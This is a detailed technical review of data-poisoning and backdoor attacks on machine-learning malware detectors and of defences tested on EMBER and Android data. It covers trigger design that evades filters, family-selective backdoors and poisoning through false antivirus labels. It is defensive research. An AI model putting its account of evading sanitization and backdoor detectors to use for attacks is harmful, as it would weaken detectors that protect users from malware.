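Isolation forest was set to flag 2% of the files, so removing the same number at random would catch about 2% of the poisoned ones. Its recall was lower than that for several of the ordinary-looking triggers, and for one it was 0% in three of the four experiments. As with the blended trigger in the older data, the poisoned files were probably more typical than the goodware around them.

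The third row of the table shows why a test must confirm that the planted attack works. When the poison went into random goodware from EMBER2024, no variant had an ASR above 17.4%. Isolation forest caught all the poison from two of the variants, but this would have prevented little harm, since the detector caught most of the triggered malware even without the filter. A company that planted poison only in random files might also conclude that its detector resists backdoors. Those two variants reached an ASR of 99% when the same number of poisoned files came from malware-like goodware. Utomo and colleagues attribute the difference to the malware-like files' closeness to the detector's boundary between the classes, which gives them more influence on where it falls.

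Recall also varied between data sets and between runs. For one ordinary-looking trigger, recall was 1% on EMBER 2018 and 10% on EMBER2024, both with malware-like goodware. In the EMBER2024 experiment, the filter missed about 1,865 of 2,080 poisoned files, and the trigger's ASR without filtering was 98.9%. For one trigger with unusual values, recall averaged 79% over three runs with a standard deviation of 18.5 points, so a single run could give a much better or much worse result.

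HDBSCAN and spectral signatures showed the same contrast. Utomo and colleagues give ranges across the two data sets for the malware-like goodware.

| Filter | Recall, two triggers with unusual values | Recall, two triggers with ordinary values |
|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN | 64.1–76.8% | 26.5–43.7% |
| Spectral signatures | 58.7–97.7% | 0.8–9.8% |

HDBSCAN's best result is consistent with the 80% limit that its minimum keep probability of 0.2 appears to impose. Its detection rates of 26.5% to 43.7% against ordinary values look better than isolation forest's, but Utomo and colleagues don't report how many benign files each filter removed. Those counts matter because in the older experiments HDBSCAN deleted so many files that a recall of 27% was worse than chance.

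Spectral signatures did far better here against unusual values than in the older study, even though it removed only 2% of the files instead of 15%. Scaling may explain the difference, because Severi and colleagues don't mention standardising the features. Their triggers included a file's size and its timestamp, which can exceed a billion and would dominate unscaled data. The studies also used different editions of EMBER and different sample sizes, so a company considering this filter should test it with and without scaling.

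Isolation forest's precision in the newer study depends on which files the 2% setting covered. Given the 100% recall, precision was also 100% if the setting covered only the benign files, but at most 50% if it covered the whole training set. Either way, the setting suited the amount of planted poison, and a company would not know that amount.

The study also used only 20% of the labelled training files and tested no neural networks and no other poison rates. It changed feature vectors without building working programs, which makes the attacks look easier than they are. When Severi and colleagues added triggers to 100 real malware files, only 47 still behaved maliciously in a sandbox with the LightGBM trigger, and 44 with the EmberNN trigger. For some of the others, the tool could not apply the trigger, mostly because the file was already too large. An ASR measured on feature vectors includes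 such files as successes.

### What a recall figure tells a defender

A recall of 100% means that the filter caught every poisoned sample of one kind, at one poisoning rate, in one data set. It is little evidence of how the filter would do against an attacker who knows which filter the company uses. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) reports that none of the existing attacks it tested could get past a range of common filters, including ones based on nearest neighbours and on singular vectors. The filters had looked reliable because those attacks weren't designed to evade them. The paper then introduces three attacks that were, and all three could evade a broad range of the filters.

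A company should therefore record the lowest recall among its planted triggers, not the average. In the LightGBM experiments by Severi and colleagues, isolation forest's recall averaged 68% over the three triggers but was 3.4% on the worst one, which an attacker who could choose the trigger would use.

A filter that catches only conspicuous poison may still limit an attacker if the triggers it misses are weaker. In the older data, the blended trigger avoided isolation forest but was less than half as successful as the other two. Without a filter, 17% of malware with the blended trigger evaded LightGBM, compared with about 41% to 44% for the rare-value and mismatched triggers. In the newer data, this difference sometimes almost disappeared. On EMBER2024, with malware-like goodware, the trigger that isolation forest caught 10% of the time had an ASR of 98.9%, compared with about 99% for the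 two it caught every time.

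## Looking for poison that is rare or protects a single malware family

The filter tests described so far mostly used backdoors that protect any malware carrying the trigger, with about 1% of the training set poisoned. An attacker who wants to protect only their own malware needs much less poison and leaves less evidence in both the data and the model.

An ordinary backdoor works only if the model learns that the trigger outweighs the signs of malice in every malware family. Defenders can test for this because adding the trigger to almost any malware changes the verdict. Jigsaw Puzzle, the family-selective backdoor by Yang and colleagues, links the trigger to the benign label much more weakly outside the protected family, so a test for a universal effect finds little.

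The poisoned samples are randomly chosen benign apps with the trigger's features added, so they don't reveal which family the attack protects either. A defender who studied that family's malware still would not know which benign apps to remove.

### Ten protected families

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on 134,759 benign and 14,775 malicious AndroZoo apps from 2015 and 2016. They trained a neural network on two-thirds of the apps and poisoned 0.1% of that training set, or roughly 100 apps. They repeated the experiment for ten randomly chosen families. Each attack success rate is an average over five training runs.

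| Protected family | Apps in the family | Features in the trigger | ASR, protected family | ASR, other malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton | 34 | 20 | 97.7% | 18.3% |
| Mobisec | 48 | 20 | 97.9% | 23.4% |
| Adwo | 60 | 34 | 81.0% | 28.2% |
| Youmi | 65 | 26 | 80.0% | 47.6% |
| Cussul | 117 | 23 | 91.6% | 66.3% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 23 | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| Anydown | 188 | 17 | 95.9% | 14.0% |
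| Leadbolt | 210 | 18 | 92.7% | 8.7% |
| Revmob | 631 | 46 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 47 | 74.2% | 12.3% |

Performance on clean apps barely changed. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.923 and 0.928 for the backdoored models and 0.926 for the clean one.

The backdoor was less selective for some families than for others. Leadbolt makes up only 1.4% of the malware, and a defender who added its trigger to a random batch would see about 10% evade detection. With Cussul's trigger, about two-thirds would evade, and the defender would notice immediately. In practice the defender doesn't have the trigger, so the tools below have to work without it.

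The attack also remained effective when moved from feature vectors to working apps, a step that often weakens a backdoor. Yang and colleagues built the triggers for three families from code in benign apps. The attack success rate was 92.5% for Mobisec, 79.1% for Leadbolt and 92.0% for Tencentprotect, and between 4.1% and 41.8% for other malware.

### What each detection tool inspects

Yang and colleagues tried four tools. They first built an ordinary backdoor, with an ASR of 99.98%, to check that the tools work on Android features. They measured STRIP and MNTD by AUC, the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

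| Tool | What it inspects | What a detection identifies | Ordinary backdoor | Family-selective backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Training samples | A group of suspect samples | No figures reported | Could not separate clean from poisoned data |
| STRIP | Files given to the finished model | One file that carries a trigger | AUC 0.801 | AUC 0.396 to 0.486 |
| MNTD | The whole model | A suspect model | AUC 0.960 | AUC 0.557 at most |
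| Neural Cleanse | The whole model | A suspect class and a possible trigger | No figures reported | Could not separate clean from backdoored models |

Only activation clustering works as a filter, because it alone outputs a list of training samples to remove. A company that got a warning from MNTD would know that it should not release the model, but not which of 100,000 apps caused the problem. It could retrain without one submitter's files at a time and see when the MNTD score drops. This is the source-by-source test described earlier, but with the MNTD score instead of accuracy, which a backdoor hardly changes. The studies discussed here did not try this, and it could only work for backdoors that MNTD can detect.

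**STRIP** mixes a file's features with those of many clean files and measures how much the model's predictions vary. If the file contains a trigger, the prediction should stay "benign" in every mixture. Yang and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered samples, mixing each with 100 others. With a threshold that wrongly rejected 15% of clean samples, STRIP missed 33.5% of triggered samples for the ordinary backdoor and 88–90% for the selective backdoors.

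Those results are weaker evidence about the protected family than they seem. Mobisec has only 48 apps, so nearly all the 2,000 triggered samples must have been goodware or other malware, which the backdoor is designed to leave mostly unaffected. STRIP might do better on triggered Mobisec apps, which are the ones that matter after release.

STRIP is also too imprecise to use as a filter, even for an ordinary backdoor. The training set held about 90,000 benign apps, so wrongly rejecting 15% of them would delete about 13,500 clean apps while catching perhaps 70 of 100 poisoned ones.

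A backdoor can defeat STRIP without being selective. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the training data for MalConv and MalConvGCG, two neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, with a clean-label backdoor meant to work for any malware. STRIP missed every triggered file when set to reject 5% of clean files. The AUC of 0.801 on Android features is therefore a poor guide to STRIP's performance on other detectors.

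**MNTD** trains a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones by their outputs. To train it, the defender first trains many "shadow" models, some clean and some with random backdoors, and gives them all the same inputs. Yang and colleagues trained 4,608 shadow models, half of them backdoored, on 2% of the clean training data. They tested the classifier on 256 clean and 256 backdoored models, with 0.1% to 0.2% poison in the selective case. When MNTD also optimised the inputs, its AUC was 0.960 for the ordinary backdoor and between 0.518 and 0.545 for the selective ones.

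MNTD's random triggers also came from different sets of features in the two tests. For the ordinary backdoor, they came from the features that pointed most strongly to goodware, as did the real trigger. For the selective attack, they came from all 10,000 features, because the narrower list worked poorly. Yang and colleagues later gave MNTD the exact list of 2,171 features from which the attacker could build a trigger in a working app. The AUC still did not rise above 0.556, so poor guesses about the trigger probably explain only part of the failure.

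MNTD detected one attack that defeats the filters. Yang and colleagues tested MNTD on gradient-boosted tree models trained on EMBER and backdoored with Severi and colleagues' blended trigger, and it separated the backdoored models from clean ones with an AUC of 0.919. The poison rate was 4%, so MNTD may do worse at the 1% rate used in the filter tests. The result is still useful to companies with tree models because MNTD needs only the model's outputs, not its activations.

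**Neural Cleanse** searches for the smallest change that makes a model give every file the same label. A class that needs an unusually small change is probably the target of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse needed 21 added features to turn files benign on three clean models, and 28, 20 and 22 on the three backdoored models. The method normally looks for a class that stands out from many others, which it can't do with only two classes. The result on clean models is also a problem, because it means that even an unpoisoned detector has combinations of about 21 features that make malware look benign.

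**Activation clustering** gave equally confusing results. Using the rule that flags a class if one of its clusters holds less than 35% of the class, it flagged the benign class in two of the three clean models and two of the three poisoned ones. It also flagged the malware class in all six models, although no malware was poisoned. The benign class's silhouette scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.13 with or without poison.

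Acting on those flags would have removed mostly clean apps. In the poisoned Leadbolt model, the smaller benign cluster held 26% of the class, or about 23,000 apps. Even if that cluster had contained every poisoned app, fewer than one in 200 of its apps would have been poisoned. Yang and colleagues report no ordinary-backdoor figures for Neural Cleanse or activation clustering, so we can't attribute these failures to selectivity alone. They suspect that correct labels and varied goodware also contributed.

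### Countermeasures for a selective backdoor

Yang and colleagues discuss scanning each malware family separately for a backdoor. But their data has 400 families, and the 13 largest supply 80% of the malware, so the others average fewer than eight apps each. A scan with a 5% false alarm rate per family would raise about 20 false alarms for every clean model. Yang and colleagues add that an attacker could split a family into sub-families with a different trigger for each, or protect only new variants that the defender hasn't seen.

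Another idea is to remove features that identify particular families, which should make it harder to build a trigger that protects only one family. The evidence comes from families that already resemble other malware. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate each of four families from the rest. Its error was 0.0313 for Cussul and 0.0088 for Tencentprotect, but 0.0010 or less for Leadbolt and Mobisec. The backdoors for Cussul and Tencentprotect were also the least selective of the four.

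However, more than 91% of triggered Cussul and Tencentprotect malware still evaded detection, and MNTD did not find the backdoor for either family. Making families look alike may therefore force the attacker to protect more of other people's malware without making the backdoor detectable. The defender would also lose features that help detect those families. Yang and colleagues did not test this idea.

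They also tested adding about two-thirds of the protected family's clean samples to the training set, correctly labeled as malware. Many companies would already have such samples from older variants. The ASR fell from 92.7% to 88.1% for Leadbolt and from 95.4% to 88.5% for Tencentprotect, but rose slightly to 99.6% for Mobisec. The triggers were not the same as in the main experiment, so small differences mean little. Training on the family's clean samples was not enough to cancel the backdoor, probably because none of them contains the trigger.

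Keeping the training data private helps only a little. When the attacker computed the trigger from 10% of the training data, the ASR for Tencentprotect fell to 49.4%, but with 20% it was back at 90.6%. For Mobisec it was at least 92.9% in both cases.

A company could also repair every model after training, without first looking for a backdoor, using a method such as the purification proposed in *PBP* (2024). But not every repair works. Against the attack by Xin and colleagues, pruning rarely used neurons and retraining the rest reduced the ASR on MalConv only from 95.4% to 88.6%.

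### Searching for a hundred files among ninety thousand

A low poison rate would make the search hard even if the backdoor were not selective. The roughly 100 poisoned apps in Yang and colleagues' experiments are about 0.11% of the benign class. At that rate, the separation condition for spectral signatures requires a gap of more than 70 standard deviations between clean and poisoned samples. A filter that removed 2% of the benign apps, about 1,800, would have a precision of about 5.6% even if it caught all the poison. HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 0.5%, the setting in the newest EMBER tests by Utomo and colleagues, would need about 450 similar apps to form a cluster, so the poisoned apps could not form one.

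A defender can make poisoned apps a larger share of the data being searched by searching smaller groups, such as one month's apps. If all 100 poisoned apps arrived in a month when the company collected 5,000 benign apps, they would be 2% of that month's goodware, the same share as in most of the filter tests. An attacker can respond by spreading the submissions over a year. This slows the attack but puts fewer than ten poisoned apps in each month's batch, too few for most filters to detect.

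Tian and colleagues tested eight defences. Compressing the feature space made some of them effective, but not isolation forest or activation clustering. *Density Boosts Everything* proposes a compression technique and training that fills the sparse regions, and claims that this improves resistance to attacks and accuracy over time.

Methods that look for samples a network learns too easily have also struggled. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) isolates the samples with the lowest loss (training error), on the theory that a network learns a trigger faster than ordinary content. In the tests by Xin and colleagues, ABL isolated none of 320 poisoned files on MalConv and eight on MalConvGCG. Picking the same number of files at random would have caught about three. The poisoned programs were harder to learn than usual because the attackers had first altered them to look more like malware to the detector.

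ABL also damaged both detectors. MalConv's accuracy on clean files fell from 98.9% to 56.0%, and its ASR rose to 99.9%. MalConvGCG's ASR fell to 0%, but its accuracy fell to 50%, which is what a detector would score on this balanced test set by labeling every file malicious.

### Poison that carries a false antivirus label

The attacks above leave the poisoned samples correctly labeled because Severi and colleagues assumed that an attacker could not change the verdicts of many independent antivirus engines. Two newer studies challenge that assumption. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) describes an attack on Android detectors that adds small malicious patterns to benign apps so that antivirus engines flag them. Changing 0.015% of the training data was enough to make a detector misclassify chosen benign apps, and the attack evaded anomaly detectors that examined the training data.

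*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the Jigsaw Puzzle team) extended the idea to Windows programs and to both kinds of error, passing malware as benign and blocking a legitimate company's program as malware. Antivirus engines still rely heavily on short byte patterns, whereas a learned detector usually summarises the whole file. A tiny edit can therefore reverse an engine's verdict while leaving the file's feature vector almost unchanged. If enough such copies enter a training set with the wrong label, the detector misjudges the original file.

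This poison has no trigger, so trigger detectors such as STRIP and Neural Cleanse don't apply. Each poisoned file looks to a filter like a slightly changed copy of a real program, and it would be an ordinary file if its label were right. In a plot of 30 altered malware files, the copies largely overlap with their originals.

The team labeled a file benign only if all 13 antivirus engines agreed, and trained eight detectors that used different kinds of features. They targeted 30 malicious and 30 benign files and added 100 altered copies of each to the training set. They describe this as a poison rate of 0.06% per target, but the copies together made up 3.7% of the training set, so the full experiment was not a low-rate attack.

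They then tried six defences. The success rate in the table is the share of the 60 original files that a detector misclassified as the attacker intended, averaged over the eight detectors.

| Defence | What it does | Success rate, labels from 13 engines | Success rate, labels from Microsoft Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.1% | 97.9% |
| Spectral signatures | Removes samples far out along one shared direction | 86.7% | 93.1% |
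| Sphere/slab filtering | Removes samples far from the centre of their class | 86.2% | 90.4% |
| Beatrix | Removes samples with unusual correlations between activations | 83.1% | 88.8% |
| Loss-based filtering | Removes samples with abnormal training loss | 82.1% | 88.5% |
| SCAn | Looks for a class that contains two distinct groups | 84.3% | 92.5% |
| DPA | Trains models on five separate parts of the data and combines them | 86.4% | 88.9% |

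Some of the printed averages differ by up to two points from the mean of the eight detectors' results, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. Each filter removed 5% of each class, so it could have removed all the poison. Instead, the attack's success rate with 13 engines fell to about the 83.3% that it reached without a defence when it used half as many copies. Yang, Wang and colleagues don't report how many poisoned files each filter caught.

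None of the six defences compares a file's label with the labels of similar files, which is the most obvious way to find a malicious program marked benign. The 100 copies would defeat a simple version of this check, because the files most similar to each copy are other copies with the same wrong label. A defender would have to group near-duplicates first, then compare each group's label with the labels of similar files outside the group.

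The team recommends finding near-duplicates with fuzzy hashes or structural features and limiting their number or weight. Their results suggest the limit must be strict. With only five copies of each target, 56.3% of attacks still succeeded. In a separate test on single files, five copies in a training set of about 169,000 made four of the eight detectors miss a WannaCry ransomware sample. Keeping one file from each group of near-duplicates might work better, but the team did not test fewer than five copies.

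They also recommend recording where files came from and doing extra checks, such as a sandbox run, on files whose labels change suddenly or sit near the threshold. The check on borderline labels would do little to catch the altered benign files. On VirusTotal, the average number of engines flagging 30 altered benign programs rose from 0 to 25.9, well past the thresholds that most data sets use. An average of 29.4 engines still flagged the 30 altered malware files, down from 52.4, so a company using VirusTotal would still have labelled most of them as malicious.

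## Using filters designed for security data

The filters tested so far came from image recognition or general statistics, and most of them search for files with unusual values. Some researchers who work on security data have instead built filters around the detector's behaviour. They train several models on different parts of the data and look for files that the models classify inconsistently. Utomo and colleagues list defences for malware classifiers that rely on model disagreement, dimension reduction or clustering. *Make Data Reliable*, an ACSAC paper, cleans malware data sets using model explanations, which attackers also use to choose a trigger's features. Researchers have tested two methods, Nested Training and iterative cluster scoring, on EMBER.

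### Nested Training

*Poisoning Attacks and Data Sanitization Mitigations for Machine Learning Models* (Venkatesan, Sikka and colleagues, 2021) presents Nested Training, a defence for systems that detect intrusions in network traffic. The paper's attack placed mislabelled samples very close to selected training points, which cut a detector's accuracy from 95% to less than 50%. Nested Training uses an ensemble, a group of models that each learn from a different subset of the training data. Ten support vector machines trained this way withstood poison that made up as much as 30% of the training set.

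Chadha, in *Trusted AI in the Cyber Domain*, a poster by one of the method's developers, outlines the procedure:

1. Train several models on different subsets of the data.
2. Rank the samples by how much the models disagree about them.
3. Build a new training set by adding samples in order of rank, presumably starting with those on which the models agree.
4. Train a new model after each addition and monitor its performance.

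A simple disagreement score is the share of models in the minority. With ten models, a file that all ten label benign scores 0, a file that splits them seven to three scores 0.3, and a file that splits them evenly gets the highest possible score, 0.5.

Disagreement between models trained on different subsets is a natural sign of mislabelled poison. A model trained on a mislabelled sample tends to repeat the wrong label, while a model trained without it tends to give the right one. Clean-label poison has no wrong label to cause this disagreement. Suppose that 6,000 of 600,000 training files carry a trigger and the defender divides the set at random into ten parts. Each part has about 600 poisoned files, still 1%, so all ten models may learn the same backdoor and label the poisoned goodware benign. If the trigger uses ordinary values, the models would probably agree even without the backdoor,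 because the files look benign.

Monitoring performance in step 4 doesn't solve this problem, because a backdoor barely affects accuracy on ordinary files. The ranking therefore has to separate poisoned samples from clean ones, which requires information other than labels.

Ho, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems*, used feature noise for this purpose. They found that poisoned samples are more sensitive than clean ones to small random changes in their features. Chadha attributes this to clean-label attacks making the model depend too heavily on the features that most strongly indicate goodware. The defender adds noise to each feature in proportion to its importance, which raises the loss of a poisoned model more than that of a clean one.

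Yudin, Reddy and colleagues similarly explain in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* that some of the changes damage the trigger, which may flip the model's answer. This explanation fits triggered malware best, because the rest of the file looks malicious. A poisoned training file is real goodware, so it still looks benign after noise has destroyed the trigger. Flips should be more common if the attacker poisoned goodware that resembles malware.

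The amount of noise also matters. Yudin and colleagues use noise to test files given to a trained model, and they warn that too little noise leaves the trigger intact, while too much makes the model's output vary even for ordinary files. A company using noise to filter training data would probably face the same trade-off.

### What the EMBER result measures

Ho and colleagues tested Nested Training on two model architectures trained on EMBER and attacked with an explanation-guided backdoor. Accuracy on triggered malware rose from 3.42% to 93.2%, and they report that the method removed most of the poisoned samples.

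They also found that the triggered malware often evaded an unpoisoned detector. In that case, Nested Training raised accuracy from 3.57% to 93.2%.

These figures make the main result harder to interpret. If they describe the same trigger and architecture, the detector missed more than 96% of the triggered malware with or without poison. A perfect filter would then have raised accuracy only to about 3.57%, so the other 90 points must have come from another effect of the procedure, perhaps noise making the detector depend less on the trigger's features.

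Such a detector would still be useful, and would resist evasion as well as poisoning. But the jump to 93.2% is weak evidence that the method finds poisoned files. A company that tries Nested Training should measure poison recall separately. The clean and filtered version in the earlier test plan would show how much of the gain remains without poison.

Ho and colleagues' main figures cover only triggered malware. For ordinary files, Severi and colleagues (2024) judge that Nested Training has a high cost and degrades the model's performance. They give no figures, but three of them, Izmailov, Oprea and De Lucia, helped develop the original method.

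The amount of computation depends on the settings. Suppose the ensemble has ten models, each trained on a tenth of the data, and the defender then rebuilds the training set in ten equal steps. Training the ensemble takes about as much computation as one full training run. The ten later models train on 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the data, which adds up to 5.5 full runs. The total of 6.5 runs is practical for LightGBM, but larger subsets or smaller steps would raise it quickly.

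The loss of accuracy is a more serious concern. Models disagree most about files near the boundary between malware and goodware, including rare programs and the first samples of new malware families. A company retrains mainly to learn from such files, but a filter based on disagreement is likely to remove them.

### Iterative cluster scoring

Severi and colleagues (2024) designed a method that needs no trusted set and works with any type of classifier. They had found that general filters did little on network traffic, where spectral signatures caught about five of 714 poisoned samples by removing 1,000, no better than chance. Their own method searches only files labelled benign:

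1. Keep only the top features from the decision-tree ranking described earlier, 16 in the case of EMBER.
2. Cluster the benign files on those features with OPTICS, a density-based method that can find both tight and loose clusters in the same data.
3. Start a "clean set" with the largest cluster and all the files labelled malicious.
4. Train a model on the clean set and calculate its average loss on each remaining cluster.
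5. Move the clusters with the lowest loss into the clean set, taking 5% of all clusters at a time.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the clean set holds 80% of the clusters.
7. Delete or alter the files in the remaining clusters, then train the final detector.

The loss for one file is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the file's recorded label. For a file labeled benign, the loss is 0.05 if the model gives it a 95% chance of being benign and 2.30 if the model gives it a 10% chance.

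The method relies on attackers poisoning few files, so that the poisoned files form small clusters. A model should have a high loss on such a cluster before it trains on files with the trigger and a very low loss afterward. Severi and colleagues tested this on network traffic that OPTICS divided into about 700 clusters. They added one cluster at a time to the training data and measured the loss on the others. The loss on the poisoned cluster hardly fell unless the model had trained on that cluster.

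This check often identified the poison by itself, but it requires training one model per cluster. With 1,000 clusters and ten minutes per model, it would take almost seven days. Adding 5% of the clusters at a time takes about 16 rounds, or less than three hours. Severi and colleagues consider that reasonable for decision trees and small neural networks.

Clustering may be harder to scale. The EMBER experiments used a random tenth of the labelled data, including about 30,000 benign files, which form about 450 million pairs. Thirty million benign files would form about 450 trillion, so a company would have to either use an index that avoids comparing distant files or cluster its data in batches.

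### A worked example of the scoring loop

Suppose a defender has 1,000 benign-labelled files in five clusters. Cluster D contains unusual but unpoisoned device drivers, and cluster P contains 20 poisoned files. In this simplified example, the defender adds one cluster per round and stops when the clean set has three of the five. Every model also trains on the malware. The table gives invented losses for each model.

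| Cluster | Files | Trained on A | Trained on A, B | Trained on A, B, C | Trained on A, B, C, D | Trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | Start | | | | |
| B | 200 | 0.10 | 0.05 | | | |
| C | 100 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.15 | | |
| D | 80 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 | |
| P | 20 | 2.30 | 2.20 | 2.15 | 2.10 | 0.05 |

The model trained on A has its lowest loss on B, so B joins the clean set. The next model has its lowest loss on C, so C joins too. The clean set now has three clusters, and the defender treats D and P as suspicious. Deleting both removes all 20 poisoned files but also 80 honest ones, for a poison recall of 100% and a precision of 20%. The training data also loses every driver, so the detector may start to flag drivers as malware.

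A second version of the method is meant to avoid such losses. The defender keeps adding clusters and records how far each cluster's loss falls when it joins the training data. In the example, the loss on B falls by 0.05 and the loss on C by 0.45, so the mean fall is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.20. The loss on D falls by 0.60, which is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The loss on P falls by 2.05, which is nine standard deviations above the mean. Severi and colleagues set the threshold at two standard deviations above the mean, so the defender would flag P and keep D.

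Anyone repeating the experiment should check the sign of the threshold, which was probably meant to be −2 rather than 2. The paper defines the change as the new loss minus the old one, so a large fall in loss gives a large negative score. The printed rule flags every cluster with a score of 2 or less, which would be nearly all of them.

### Deleting suspicious clusters or patching them

The simplest response to suspicious clusters is to delete them. Severi and colleagues also tried patching, which keeps the files but overwrites their most important features with values drawn at random from the clean set. This should destroy the trigger while letting the detector still learn from unusual goodware.

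They compared the two responses on LightGBM. The table shows the ASR when the defender flags clusters by the fall in loss. Results in the first three rows are averaged over the rare-value and mismatched triggers, and all results are averaged over two random seeds.

| Trigger | Poison rate | ASR, no defence | ASR after deletion | ASR after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-value and mismatched | 0.5% | 24.5% | 5.6% | 19.5% |
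| Rare-value and mismatched | 1% | 34.3% | 6.5% | 36.1% |
| Rare-value and mismatched | 2% | 59.4% | 6.4% | 47.2% |
| Blended | 0.5% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 19.9% |
| Blended | 1% | 9.1% | 1.8% | 36.0% |
| Blended | 2% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 36.4% |

Deletion reduced the ASR in every case. At a poison rate of 4%, the highest Severi and colleagues tried on EMBER, the ASR fell from 98.67% to 7.03% for the rare-value and mismatched triggers and from 49.04% to 1.45% for the blended one. The ASR after deletion hardly depends on the poison rate, which suggests that the remaining 6% or 7% comes mostly from something other than missed poison. Some triggered malware might evade any detector trained on the reduced data.

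The simpler rule, which deletes every cluster outside the first 80%, gave an ASR of 6% to 7% at three of the four poison rates and 20.98% at a poison rate of 2%. The 20.98% is an average of only four models, one for each combination of two triggers and two seeds. If three of them had an ASR of 6%, the fourth's would have been about 66%. A company should look at each run separately, because an average can hide a model whose backdoor survived.

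Patching made the blended trigger more successful at every poison rate in the table. Severi and colleagues say that patching prevents the attack poorly on EMBER, but they do not explain why it can be worse than no defence. One possible explanation is that part of the trigger lies outside the patched features and survives. Another is that randomly drawn values create combinations that no real program has. Because the files keep their benign labels, the detector may learn to associate these combinations with goodware.

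Patching did much better on CTU-13, a network traffic dataset that includes botnet traffic. With the 80% rule and a gradient-boosted model, the ASR without a defence was between 50.7% and 88.5%. Deletion reduced it to between 0% and 6.5%, and patching to between 0% and 11%. Patching gave a higher F1 score at two of the five poison rates, by 4.7 and 5.5 percentage points.

The better rule for flagging clusters also differed between the two data sets. On EMBER, the fall in loss was the more reliable signal. On CTU-13, deletion based on that signal left an ASR of 30% to 53% at four of the five poison rates, far worse than with the 80% rule. A company would have to test both rules on its own data.

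### Whether the false alarms are tolerable

Deletion caused more false alarms than patching on EMBER, and the false positive rate reached 2.43% with the blended trigger. Severi and colleagues do not list the rate for an undefended detector trained on the same tenth of the data, so the increase caused by deletion has to be estimated.

LightGBM trained on the full, clean data in their 2020 study had a false positive rate of 1.12%. This is a lower reference point for the undefended rate, since a model with a tenth of the data would probably do worse. Patching, at 1.64%, is a rough upper one because it keeps every file. Deletion at a poison rate of 1% had a false positive rate of 2.08%. If the undefended rate lies between 1.12% and 1.64%, deletion added about 0.4 to 1 percentage points, or 4,400 to 9,600 extra false alarms per million benign files.

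Some of this increase comes from a shift in the balance between false alarms and missed malware. If the test set is half malware, as in the standard EMBER split, the published F1 scores imply that the detector caught about 98.5% of ordinary malware when trained after deletion and about 98.2% when trained after patching. Deleting benign files made the detector slightly more likely to call any file malicious. A company could undo part of the shift by requiring a higher score before it raises an alarm.

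A false positive rate of 2% is too high for an antivirus product, and twenty times the 0.1% that Joyce and colleagues give as the ceiling for many detection tasks. But the undefended model in the 2020 study would also fail this standard at its default setting, so the rate alone does not rule out the defence. Companies set the alarm threshold to meet a fixed false positive rate and then measure how much malware the detector still catches. The useful comparison would be the detection rate with and without the filter at a 0.1% false positive rate, which Severi and colleagues do not report.

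The damage may be greater for other models. With the 80% rule, a neural network on CTU-13 had an F1 score between 46% and 65%, compared with 86% to 97% for gradient boosting. Between 11% and 32% of the poison remained in the clean set. Even an F1 score of 65% is too low for practical use, whether the main cause was the deletion or the network itself.

### If the largest cluster contains poison

The procedure depends on the starting cluster being clean. If it contains poisoned files, every model in the loop may learn the backdoor. The other poisoned clusters will then have a low loss, and the defender will add them early instead of isolating them.

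Severi and colleagues assume that the largest cluster is clean because attackers want to plant few files. They say this cluster usually contains at least half of the training set. Their argument makes it unlikely that poisoned files make up the largest cluster, but some could still be in a large cluster of ordinary goodware.

The 2025 version of the paper, published at a military communications conference, considers an attacker who aims for this. It describes the attack as difficult because the attacker would have to estimate where the data is densest and still keep the trigger effective, and it reports no known attack that tries. This is less reassuring because some of the ordinary-looking triggers that Utomo and colleagues tested escaped isolation forest completely and still worked. Nobody appears to have checked which cluster files with such triggers would join.

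A company that tests its filter with planted poison can record which cluster each planted file joins. It could also choose the starting files by provenance, for example by keeping only those files in the largest cluster that come from publishers with a long record. This would keep files from new accounts out of the starting set, but the first model would train on less varied data.

### If the trigger looks like ordinary goodware

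A poisoned cluster stands out only if a clean model has a high loss on it. This is likely when the trigger uses rare or mismatched values, which often made a clean EmberNN misclassify the poisoned goodware. A cluster with a blended trigger might have a low loss from the start.

The tests on network traffic show this weakness more clearly. Severi and colleagues used a trigger generated to resemble normal traffic, and at the 80% cut-off between 31% and 65% of its poison was already in the gradient-boosted model's clean set. Flagging clusters by the fall in loss did not solve the problem. At the lowest poison rate, 0.1%, the ASR was 35.8% after deletion, compared with 29.8% without a defence. At the highest, 5%, deletion reduced the ASR from 62.1% to 43.0%. Deletion did work against the blended trigger on EMBER, so a company can't predict from the general type of trigger whether it will work.

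### If the attacker adapts

The method relies on the assumption, discussed earlier, that triggers use important features, so a trigger made only of other features could evade it. Severi and colleagues think such a trigger would be hard to build. Their argument is stronger for Windows programs than for Android apps, where attackers can edit far more features.

Severi and colleagues also discuss attackers who use several triggers or add many odd files to the data, though they did not test any adaptive attack. Using several triggers would spread the poison over more clusters, but the detector would have fewer files from which to learn each trigger. Adding odd files could disrupt the 80% rule, because the rule counts clusters and its cut-off therefore depends on how many unusual clusters the data contains. The attacker would have to change a large part of the training set, however, which a defender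 might notice. A company can watch for this by tracking the number of high-loss clusters each month, and a cap on each source would make the attack harder.

The filters may also miss rare poison. The lowest poison rate in the EMBER experiments was 0.5%, or about 300 of 60,000 training files. The family-selective backdoors needed only about 0.1%, and OPTICS might not group so few files into a separate cluster. The poisoned apps may also differ little from clean goodware on the features that matter most for detecting malware in general.

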